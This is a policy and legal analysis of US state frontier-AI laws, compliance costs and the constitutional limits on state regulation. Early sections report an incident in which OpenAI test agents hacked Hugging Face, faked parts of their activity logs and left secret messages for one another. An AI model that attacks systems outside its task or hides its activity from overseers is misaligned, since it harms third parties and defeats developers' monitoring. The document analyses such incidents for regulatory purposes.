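One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product, but the test used a version that customers could not buy and that OpenAI had made less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. A New York law requiring excellent filters on every model sold in the state would not have prevented this attack, because OpenAI was not selling the versions it tested and had deliberately turned the filters off.

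### Which state duties applied

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, so SB 53 was the only one of the three frontier statutes that bound OpenAI. It required the company to follow its published safety framework and to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These duties applied even to a prototype that nobody could buy. But the public learned of OpenAI's part in the hack because the company chose to disclose it.

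A state official told legislators on August 10 that the hack fell below SB 53's threshold for an incident report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had found this less clear in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They focused on a model's deception of its developer, the only type of reportable incident that doesn't require an injury.

Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. But OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking inside the test environment, not an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably did not cover the hack. They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought an increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to show, because the hack was far from causing mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

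The METR and Redwood report came out in late August, after the official testified. It found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left secret messages for one another, according to Mission Local. This makes deception much easier to show, but it doesn't make the increase in catastrophic risk easier to show. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend for AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident under SB 53.

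The hack is therefore evidence against relying on sale rules, but it does not show that the current development rules work. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, September 2026) reports that Governor Newsom then ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations.

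New York's statute, which takes effect in January 2027, might reach a similar hack after that date because it covers models "operating in whole or in part" in the state. If a prototype broke into a computer in Manhattan, New York could argue that the model was operating there. For that argument to succeed, a court would have to accept that a model can come under New York law because its developer lost control of it.

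### Stolen models and open weights

A thief who copies Halyard's weights gets the model without buying it. The filters on Halyard's servers do not come with the weights, and the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A New York rule about safe answers would bind Halyard but have no practical effect on the thief. Criminal law covers the thief, but New York can enforce it only if someone identifies the thief and brings them to court.

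*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, argues that regulation should start early in development, partly because of the risk of theft. Halyard may hold valuable weights for months before it sells anything. It has a strong commercial reason to protect them, but its loss from a theft could be much smaller than the damage from an attack made possible by the stolen model, so it may spend less on security than the public would want. Arnold and Llerena would also make developers report the theft of a model even if no one has been hurt yet, which the current statutes do not require.

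When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them legally. Ansari found that fine-tuning can remove the controls built into a model. Controls that a cloud company applies from outside can survive, but they don't help when someone runs the model on their own machine. In most of the favorable ratings, Ansari assumes a cooperative commercial provider and users without great resources or skill.

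Perault and Ramaswamy draw a different lesson from the same facts. They think it is unfair to make an open developer answer for distant uses of its model, because the developer cannot control what other people do with it. This is a good objection to punishing a developer for a stranger's crime, but a weaker one to testing before release, because the developer cannot take a dangerous model back afterward.

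Rules on how models are used still apply to open models. Someone in Albany who uses a downloaded model to defraud a neighbor has still committed fraud. The threat of prosecution is less likely to deter someone planning mass murder, who may not expect to be caught or may not care.

State rules on AI development also have a large gap, because a state can do little about a developer in Chengdu with no business in the United States. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that countless open models are already free to download and that many come from overseas. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has a reason to stress this threat. But if Lehane is right, regulating American developers would only delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months.

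### Models sold only in other states

Suppose Halyard stops selling in New York, and a customer in Ohio uses its model to attack a hospital in Albany. New York's sale rules would not apply. The state could prosecute the attacker, who intended to cause harm there, if it could find and extradite them.

A requirement that Halyard test its models better might have prevented the attack. But New York's legal claim to impose one is weakest here, because Halyard has no customers, employees or computers in the state. Washington State could regulate Halyard's safety staff directly, but New Yorkers would depend on Washington or Congress to act.

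### What regulators can learn from outside

Supporters of development rules also argue that regulators cannot judge a model's safety from the product alone. Arnold and Llerena describe a major gap between what companies and governments know about AI and its risks. They expect developers to use their most capable models before customers do, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A New York official with a Halyard subscription would test the public version, with its filters, and learn little about a prototype in Seattle. KQED reports that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that did not disclose it.

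OpenAI limited what outside experts could examine about the Hugging Face incident. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had handled the problem. A regulator with legal powers could have refused those terms.

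However, a state agency may not know how to use better access. Arnold and Llerena, who want more reporting, acknowledge that states often lack the resources and expertise to deal with national security risks. They also criticize state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use. Such restrictions could keep an Illinois agency from passing on a warning about a prototype in Seattle.

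Perault and Ramaswamy add that assessing catastrophic risks could distract a company from routine safety problems that affect more people. This is plausible for a small company, but the heaviest duties in the final statutes apply only to large developers. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so there is little direct evidence on whether the new duties improve safety.

Badly designed duties can also reduce what regulators learn. If a company has to report only when it assesses risk, and no law sets a minimum standard for assessments, it has an incentive to do fewer or weaker ones. SB 53 is open to this problem because it requires "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize, although its own framework may commit it to making one.

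Independent auditors could supply the expertise that states lack. Illinois will require them from 2028. California has enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. But an auditor needs Halyard's internal records, and if Halyard doesn't consent, only a legal duty can guarantee access to them.

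### Whether liability after harm would be enough

A state can also obtain records by investigating after something goes wrong. In August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) lists consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes among the laws the company may have broken. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, and neither the letter nor the subpoena depended on a frontier AI statute.

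California's lawsuit of November 2026 also targets work done before release. Besides complaining about safeguards, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls the company a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, and it does not require a sale. Perault and Ramaswamy could fairly cite these cases as proof that general laws can respond to an incident that SB 53's reporting rule missed.

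However, these laws are hard to apply to internal testing. Nobody in Alabama had bought OpenAI's prototype, so the state would probably have to connect its case to what the company had told consumers about safety. California's case has just begun, and a court may decide that nuisance law does not cover how a company tests software.

The attorneys general also went well beyond regulating use. They asked OpenAI to stop all tests of the kind that led to the hack until it could show it would run them responsibly. In effect, officials from Iowa, Texas and thirteen other states were demanding a rule on how a San Francisco laboratory develops its models. If courts imposed such rules through consumer law, developers would have to follow them without a statute's definitions and size thresholds. Relying only on general law could therefore give a company less certainty than SB 53 does.

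Liability can still encourage a developer to prevent harm without a regulator deciding how. It works best when victims can identify who hurt them, which may be difficult with AI agents. Booth reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. A smaller victim might never have found out who was responsible.

A court must also have power over the developer. Under *Walden*, the Supreme Court's 2014 decision on jurisdiction, injuring someone who lives in a state is not enough to give that state's courts this power. If Halyard's agents escaped a test and chose a target in New York that nobody at Halyard had considered, it is unclear whether Halyard would have directed any conduct at New York.

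A developer cannot pay damages beyond its assets and insurance, so a company that a $10 billion accident could bankrupt has little extra financial reason to avoid a $100 billion one. Compensation also comes too late for people who have died. *Certified Safe* describes a 1937 American medicine whose maker had checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was toxic. The medicine killed more than 100 people, and Congress responded by requiring drug companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

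### Whether a bar on sale would close the gaps

*Certified Safe* proposes a similar system for AI, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission to start a large enough training run. During training, the regulator would set requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them. The developer could deploy the model only after it passed.

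A state could pass a simpler law that bars the sale of any model to its residents until the developer has tested it and protected its weights. This would give the state information before release instead of after an accident. If the law also covered websites that host open weights, developers who release weights openly would have a reason to test a model while they could still fix it.

The bar on sale would be less useful against theft. Halyard would have to secure a model during training only if it later wanted to sell it in the state, and losing the right to sell would not bring stolen weights back. The bar also would not have stopped the Hugging Face hack, since OpenAI never planned to sell the prototype.

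*Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, as the first of five major challenges to its scheme. The scheme's requirement that developers get permission before training would help, because it applies before there is a product. But it regulates development, and a state's authority to do that is most secure over developers that work within its borders.

Tying every duty to release can also make the assessments worse. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR has argued for periodic reporting instead, because companies may rush their assessments before a launch. Periodic reports can also cover models a company never releases.

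The table shows what New York could do about each risk if the developer works in other states. "Sale rules" here means rules about the finished product.

| Risk | Sale rules | Use rules | Development rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uses a model for fraud or discrimination | Can require filters and warnings | Apply fully, and are usually the best remedy | Add little |
| A customer uses a model sold in New York to plan a mass attack | Can require the model to refuse, but filters can fail | Punish the attacker, often too late | Can require testing before release |
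| A model escapes or causes harm during internal use | Do not apply | Allow investigations and lawsuits afterward | Can require monitoring and security, but New York's legal claim is weak |
| Someone steals unreleased weights | Do not apply | Apply to the thief, if anyone can find them | Can require security, but with the same weak legal claim |
| People run openly released weights on their own machines | Apply only to companies that host or offer the model | Apply to users whom the state can identify | Can require testing before release, but are hard to enforce abroad |
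| A model never offered in New York harms New Yorkers | Do not apply | Apply to people who cause harm there, if courts can reach them | Could prevent the harm, but New York probably cannot impose them |

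## What compliance costs, and whether a model can be changed for one state alone

People in Ohio would have little reason to care about New York's rules if Halyard could offer one model in New York and a different one everywhere else. Frazier argues that it can't, because a second frontier training run is "a billion dollar undertaking", unlike building a separate set of pig pens. Each run may also take months, so no developer can do one for each of the 50 states.

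The farmers in *Ross* argued that pork was hard to separate by state, and they lost. Halyard therefore can't defeat a law merely by showing that its model is hard to change for one state alone. It also matters whether the law requires a different model and what it would cost Halyard to follow the law everywhere.

### The price of a second training run

The frontier statutes apply when training takes more than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a run that size at around $100 million.

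Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for checking such figures. They divide the number of operations by the number one chip completes in an hour, which gives chip-hours, and multiply that by the hourly rental price. They assume a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, 15 to 35 percent of which goes to useful work, at a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With those inputs, a run of 10^26 operations takes between 80 million and 190 million chip-hours and costs between $120 million and $560 million. The inputs describe the chips that two Chinese developers used, and an American developer with better ones would probably pay near the bottom of that range or less.

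The largest training runs cost more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates through July 2026, puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4. Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Frazier's figure is therefore too high for a model just over the threshold, but reasonable for the biggest models companies are likely to train next.

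But a second version would cost less to develop than the first. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final training runs behind its released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. Halyard could reuse nearly all of that work for a New York version, so it would mainly pay for the final run again. That run would also occupy its chips for months, which could delay its next model.

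Halyard could often avoid even that by training one base model and then fine-tuning separate versions of it. For a model at the threshold, fine-tuning with 15 percent of the original training compute would cost over $15 million, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, but many changes to a model's behavior need far less compute.

### Which rules would require a different model

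The table sorts possible state rules by what Halyard would have to change. The first four are hypothetical.

| Rule | What Halyard would change | Could it comply for one state alone? | In the frontier laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not train on certain data | Pre-training | Only with a second training run | No |
| Refuse to help with pathogens | Fine-tuning, or a filter on answers | Yes, by filtering requests from that state | No |
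| Show users a warning | Website or app | Yes | No |
| Do not offer a model that failed a set test | Who has access | Yes, by blocking users in that state | No |
| Carry out the tests promised in the safety framework | Testing | No, but one set of tests serves every state | All three |
| Secure unreleased weights as the framework promises | Security | No, but the same security serves every state | All three |
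| Publish documents and report incidents | Paperwork | Yes | All three |
| Hire an independent auditor | Access to records and staff | One audit could serve several states | Illinois only |

Frazier's argument works for the first row. If New York banned a type of training data, Halyard would have to train a second model, give everyone the New York version or leave New York. None of the three frontier laws contains a rule like that. California's vetoed 2024 bill came somewhat closer. According to ZwillGen, it required safety procedures before training and a full shutdown capability, both of which SB 53 dropped. These requirements would still have changed how a developer ran its training more than what the model learned.

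The testing and security duties are indivisible in a different sense. Halyard can't test a model for New Yorkers and leave it untested for Ohioans, but it has no reason to want to, because it tests the model once and the results are valid everywhere. Being unable to confine a duty to one state does little harm when the duty costs little. The cost rises if a test reveals a danger and the framework then requires new safeguards or a delay. Halyard could hold the model back from New York alone, since New York's law covers only models with a link to the state. Holding it back from California alone might not work, because SB 53, read literally, requires a large developer to follow its framework for all its frontier models.

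Filters are much easier to confine to one state, at least for a model that runs on Halyard's own servers, because Halyard can tell roughly where its users are. Some New Yorkers would hide their location, but a law could require only reasonable efforts. A developer that publishes its weights can't control which filters people use in each state, so it has to choose one version for the whole country.

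### Published estimates of compliance costs

Evidence on the cost of compliance is poor. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to state bodies and calls some of them "unknown but potentially significant".

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used leading language models to estimate, from the text of New York's RAISE Act, how many hours of work the bill would require of a frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The June 2025 bill was more demanding than the final law. Rinehart describes it as including regular outside audits and five years of record-keeping.

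Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, collects hourly wages for converting compliance hours into dollars, using an official study of California privacy rules and market data. They run from $42.67 for a compliance officer to $395 for a contract software engineer, with a lawyer at $100.61 and a cybersecurity consultant at $148. At the lawyer's rate, the first year of compliance with RAISE would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. At the engineer's rate, the top estimate would be $1.1 million.

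A Biden administration proposal offers a rough comparison. It would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The administration estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year for as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups called this estimate far too low. The head of a payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Rinehart consulted three language models, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

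All of these numbers could be badly wrong, and Rinehart calls them "heroic". A 2018 government audit of official paperwork estimates found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Language models also have no special access to what happens inside a compliance department.

European estimates are higher in percentage terms. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one study that put the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act at up to 17 percent of a system's total cost, and another that put it as high as €400,000 for some types of system. The percentage should not be applied to frontier models, because 17 percent of a $300 million training run would be $51 million, an implausible amount for writing and filing documents. The AI Act also sets many detailed requirements for particular uses, such as medical devices, that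 the state frontier laws do not.

Companies have said more about the existence of these costs than about their size. SpaceX named the California and New York laws among the regulatory risks facing its xAI subsidiary, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). A company selling shares has good reason to list every risk it can identify, so the filing is weak evidence that the costs are large.

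When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. If so, the law adds only part of the total cost of the work for those companies, because they would have done most of it anyway. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since a law that matches its existing practices burdens its competitors more. But safety frameworks published before 2026 support the claim.

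### Halyard's costs

Suppose Halyard's latest model cost $300 million to train. The table compares ways of complying with a state's rules, using high estimates for the paperwork. The figure for extra testing is based on an assumption of 20 more safety staff at $500,000 each.

| Way of complying | Cost | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Train a second model from the beginning | $300 million | 100% |
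| Fine-tune a separate version with 15% of the original computing | $45 million | 15% |
| Do more safety testing, once for all states | $10 million a year | 3% |
| Write and file the documents (2,810 hours at $395) | $1.1 million | 0.4% |

The second model costs about 270 times as much as the documents. Even if the true number of hours were ten times Rinehart's estimate, the documents would still cost less than 4 percent of the training run.

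The testing row matters more, because 2,810 hours can't include much laboratory work. Ten people running tests for a year would work about 20,000 hours. Whether the law adds to Halyard's testing costs depends on how much testing the company would have done without it.

A delay could cost more than either. If the new model would bring in $40 million a month, a two-month delay would cost Halyard $80 million in sales, though it might recover some later. The frontier laws don't set a waiting period, but they could still cause a delay by holding Halyard to a promise it would otherwise have broken under pressure from a competitor, which is arguably their purpose.

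### A startup's costs

If a startup in Boise, Idaho, with $20 million in annual revenue builds an app on Halyard's model, the New York law imposes no obligations on it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

The startup also has no duties if it trains its own model below the threshold, and most small developers are well below it. Denain and Wu's figures imply that MiniMax, a Chinese developer large enough to be listed in Hong Kong, spent about $32 million on the final training runs for all its 2025 models, less than a single run at the threshold would cost.

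If investors gave the startup $100 million to train a model just over the threshold, the company would become a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to produce a short report with each new model and report serious incidents. The federal proposal for quarterly reports is a fair guide to the work involved. At the consultant's rate of $148 an hour, 333 to 1,140 hours would cost $49,000 to $169,000, less than 1 percent of the startup's revenue. The payments executive's highest figure would be about 4 percent of revenue.

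A second training run would cost the startup five years' revenue. If a state's rules required one, the startup would probably leave that state or give every customer the version that the strictest state required.

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that paperwork also favors large companies, because a startup may have no general counsel or policy staff. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law which found that profits fell 12 percent at small companies and less than 5 percent at large ones. But that law applies to almost any business that handles personal data, while the frontier laws leave out nearly all startups.

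That could change as computing gets cheaper, because the threshold is a fixed number of operations. Epoch AI dates the first known model above 10^26 operations to February 2025 and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of their developers will be small, but the $500 million revenue test would still exempt them from the heaviest duties.

### When a local rule becomes a national practice

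Companies sometimes apply one government's rule everywhere without being told to. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked when this would happen with the EU's AI rules. They build on work by the legal scholar Anu Bradford and identify five conditions that make it more likely:

- The market is large enough that companies would rather comply than leave.
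- The rule is stricter than the rules elsewhere. Otherwise there is nothing to spread.
- The government can write workable rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product more expensive or slightly worse.
- Maintaining two versions costs more than offering the compliant version to everyone.

The last condition generalizes Frazier's point. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change made near the start of development "early forking" and expect it to push companies toward a single version. A ban on certain training data would require early forking, but a filter requirement would not, so companies could more easily leave the filter off in other states.

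California clearly meets the first condition. ICLE, a research group that favors lighter regulation, reports that the state has 12 percent of the country's population and 14 percent of its economy. It calls the resulting choice "coercive", since the alternative to following California's standards nationally is losing the California market. The second condition is more doubtful for SB 53, because the major developers had published safety frameworks before the law required them. It's too early to judge the third.

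Siegmann and Anderljung thought requirements on risk management, record-keeping and transparency were especially likely to spread, and the frontier laws consist mostly of such requirements. Customers hardly notice them, and a developer would save little by handling them differently in each state.

The published frameworks fit this prediction. OpenAI promises in its framework to assess each new model, not just those sold in California. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes a plan for evaluating the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. These risks come from the model itself, so an evaluation done for Californian customers also applies to customers elsewhere. Not all of this is due to California, however, because Anthropic already had a company-wide policy.

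Rules can also spread because other legislatures copy them. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's rewriting of RAISE a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". New York also cut its maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, DLA Piper lawyer Danny Tobey calls the California and New York laws "bicoastal pillars" of a possible national standard.

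The copying lowers the cost for Halyard, because one framework can satisfy both states. Cars provide a precedent on a larger scale. ICLE reports that 17 states and the District of Columbia have adopted California's emissions standards for light vehicles, and that the standards cover more than 40 percent of the American market. Congress specifically allowed states to adopt those standards, but it has given them no comparable permission for AI.

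### Products withheld from Illinois

Companies sometimes withhold a product or feature from particular states. Illinois's biometric privacy law, at issue in *Patel v. Facebook*, requires companies to get consent before scanning a person's face. In 2018 Google did not offer Illinois users an app feature that matched selfies with faces in paintings. Sony does not sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog learns to recognize its owners' faces. Meta turned off some camera effects in Illinois and Texas in 2022, while denying that the effects used facial recognition.

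Siegmann and Anderljung's conditions help explain why these companies withdrew features instead of changing them for the whole country. A company can cheaply switch off a feature for one state, and few customers will leave over a missing camera effect. The legal risk was also large, because Illinois lets individuals sue for at least $1,000 and the companies had millions of users. Facebook paid $650 million to settle *Patel*.

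These examples count against the claim that digital products can't be divided by state. They also show that dividing a product can leave a state's residents with less. A frontier developer has much weaker reasons to leave California over SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek penalties and the maximum is $1 million per violation. OpenAI kept releasing models after the law took effect.

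### Applying the balancing test

To win under *Pike*, Halyard would have to show that a law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy note that the farmers in *Ross* could limit their costs by applying California's rule to all their pigs, separating some pigs for California, or no longer selling there. They could also pass some of the cost on to customers. Halyard has most of these options under the New York law. It can follow one framework everywhere for perhaps $1 million in paperwork and some additional testing, or it can leave. The farmers lost even though they alleged a 9.2 percent rise in production costs, and Halyard's added cost is proportionally much smaller when compared with a $300 million training run.

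A ban on training data would give Halyard a much stronger case. Complying would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Halyard would have no cheap way to make a separate version for New York. The ban would also affect customers in every other state, which is the sort of harm that concerned Chief Justice Roberts in *Ross*. Frazier (2026) similarly warns in *The Obstruction Doctrine* that state laws could deprive consumers across the country of AI's benefits. A court might still uphold the ban if the state proved that the data made attacks much easier and that a filter would not work.

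SB 53 is harder to defend than New York's law on this point because, read literally, it would cover even developers that have left California. Compliance would cost each developer little, but California would struggle to name a local benefit from regulating a company with no users or operations in the state, unless it relied on the danger of a model being stolen or escaping.

### Proving the benefit of preventing a disaster

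The benefits of the frontier laws are harder to estimate than the costs, because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a state law cuts it in half. The law would raise the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe from about 90 percent to about 95 percent. A decade without one would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the law worked.

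A state could instead calculate how much the law would need to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Suppose ten developers each spend $1.1 million a year on California's paperwork, and a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage nationwide. Courts applying *Pike* count local benefits, so the relevant damage is the share that falls on Californians, which might be 12 percent, or $1.2 billion. The law would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of the catastrophe by about 0.9 percentage points. If each developer also had to spend $10 million a year on extra testing, the law would have to cut the chance by about nine points, which is hard to believe. With the same testing costs but a $100 billion catastrophe, the required cut falls back to about 0.9 points, and nobody knows which of these numbers is closest to the truth.

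Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *The Evidence Gap* that judges rarely have the evidence to weigh costs and benefits well. They add that the "clearly excessive" test is vague, because it doesn't specify whether $2, $3 or $4 of cost for every $1 of benefit is too much. They propose that legislatures publish estimates of a bill's costs, benefits and alternatives before passing it, then review the results every six to twelve months. Federal economists would analyze burdensome state laws, and companies could report their costs anonymously.

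Several of these proposals would also help a state defend a good law, as Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge. Anonymous reports from companies deserve some skepticism, since a company that dislikes a law has a reason to exaggerate its cost. Better accounting would improve estimates of a law's costs more than estimates of its benefits, because a state can count lawyers' hours within a year but may never observe the disaster it is trying to prevent.

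When evidence is missing, the state usually has the advantage. The challenger must prove the burden, and *Pike* refers to "putative" benefits, so a state need not show that a disaster would certainly have happened without the law. ICLE, which wants stricter review, complains that courts have become reluctant to weigh a law's local benefits against its burdens elsewhere.

### Whether the laws actually conflict

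A developer would have a stronger claim if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's. In the 1959 mudguard case, Illinois required curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not legally use the same pair in both states.

The frontier laws don't conflict in that way. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's 15 days, but Halyard can meet both by reporting within 72 hours. Illinois also requires an audit, which neither California nor New York forbids. The essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog rejects the idea that state AI laws are constitutionally suspect just because they differ.

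Rules that seem contradictory may not conflict if each applies only to people in its own state. If one state required a model to refuse certain medical questions and another required it to answer them, Halyard could use a different filter in each state. A conflict over training would be much harder to solve, because if one state banned training on a dataset and another required it, no single model could satisfy both.

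Duplication is a more likely problem. If all 50 states required separate paperwork, and each state's paperwork took 1,600 hours a year at $395 an hour, Halyard would pay about $32 million a year. That is roughly a tenth of the cost of its training run, and more than the Boise startup's revenue. A legislature can avoid adding to that total by accepting a framework or report the developer has already written for another state.

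## What courts have said in lawsuits over state AI laws

xAI has sued three states over AI laws. Only its Colorado suit argued that a state was regulating conduct outside its borders, and Colorado repealed that law before any reported ruling on the point. The suits have therefore settled nothing about whether New York can regulate Halyard's work in Seattle. So far the main fight has been over free speech.

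| | California AB 2013 | Colorado AI Act | Minnesota "nudification" ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Publish a summary of training data | Take care to prevent discrimination by AI, and disclose the risks | Do not let users create realistic fake nudes of real people |
| Whom it covers | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Developers doing business in Colorado | Website operators, software developers and others who let users make such images |
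| xAI's claims about territory | None | Regulation of conduct outside Colorado, and too heavy a burden on interstate commerce | None |
| xAI's other claims | Speech, property, vagueness | Speech, equal protection, vagueness | Speech |
| Ruling on territory | None | None reported | None |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, with an appeal apparently pending | Repealed | On hold during xAI's appeal |

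Most rulings so far concern preliminary injunctions, which stop a state from enforcing a law while the case continues. A judge deciding whether to grant one considers whether the challenger will probably win, whether it would suffer harm that money can't repair, and whether an injunction would serve the public interest. A judge can refuse solely because the challenger hasn't shown such harm, so a refusal does not always mean that the law is valid.

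### California's training-data law

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The duty begins when a developer makes a system available to Californians, wherever the system was trained. Supporters of state regulation want the frontier laws to work the same way.

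xAI sued on December 29, 2025. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists its claims: that the law compels xAI to speak, takes its property and is too vague. It lists no claim about territory, although xAI's main supercomputer is in Tennessee. xAI would have had trouble making one, since it has its headquarters in Palo Alto and offers Grok to Californians.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law. He accepted that xAI could sue before California had tried to penalize it. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI showed a credible threat because the state had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it. For its property claim, xAI had to show that the information it would publish was a trade secret. PPC Land describes that claim as too abstract to succeed.

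MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Judge Bernal as finding that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but an injunction normally requires a likelihood of success, which is a higher standard. The judge only declined to suspend the law while the case went on, so AI Law Wiki goes too far in calling the decision the first by a federal court "upholding" a state AI transparency law.

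xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July 2026 California urged the court to affirm, arguing that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed together with 28 scholars and civil society groups, supported the state. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled yet.

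The same court's November ruling on climate reports should help the state, because a training data summary, like the emissions reports the court allowed, is a factual account of a company's own operations. But that ruling did not address trade secrets, so xAI's property claim could still succeed if the company identified particular secrets that the summary would reveal.

Of the three laws that xAI has challenged, AB 2013 is the most like SB 53, since both require developers to publish information about how they build models. If California lost, developers would have a free-speech argument against transparency reports and perhaps safety frameworks, wherever they are based. Even if California won, the case would leave open whether a state can regulate models developed elsewhere, because courts normally decide only the claims that the parties raise.

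### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's AI Act, SB24-205, required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and medical care. Developers also had to disclose risks of discrimination to the attorney general, the public and the businesses using their systems. Each violation carried a $20,000 penalty, and only the attorney general could enforce the law.

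The main links between Colorado's AI law and the state were that the developer did business there and the person the law protected lived there, regardless of where anyone built or used the system. In its complaint, xAI argued that the law therefore applied nationwide whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, however hard that was to foresee.

xAI made two arguments under the dormant Commerce Clause. It said that Colorado was directly regulating development and deployment that took place entirely elsewhere, and that the burden on interstate commerce far outweighed any local benefit. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* reports that the claim about territory also relied on the "horizontal separation of powers", the idea that the Constitution's structure keeps states out of one another's affairs. This was a sensible addition after the Supreme Court's decision in *Ross*,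 which left open what part of the Constitution limits direct regulation of other states.

Even so, xAI would probably have struggled to defeat the whole law on territorial grounds. It had chosen to serve customers in Colorado, and the Tenth Circuit, which covers the state, had allowed states to set conditions on local sales even before *Ross*.

Colorado had a weaker case for applying its law to decisions made in other states about Colorado residents who were there at the time. A court could have dealt with that problem by limiting the law to decisions made in Colorado. xAI would then still have had to comply for its Colorado customers.

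The argument about burdens would have depended on what compliance involved. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* quotes xAI as saying compliance would require "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model". The costs of these three options differ greatly, and a developer can often constrain a model's answers in one state alone. If constraining Grok was enough, xAI's burden was much smaller than it suggested in its complaint.

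xAI's remaining claims would have applied equally to a developer in Denver. It argued that the law forced it to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views, in violation of the First Amendment, and that key terms such as "high-risk" were too vague. It also objected that the law treated some unequal treatment as unlawful discrimination while allowing it when the purpose was to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI said that this exception violated the Equal Protection Clause.

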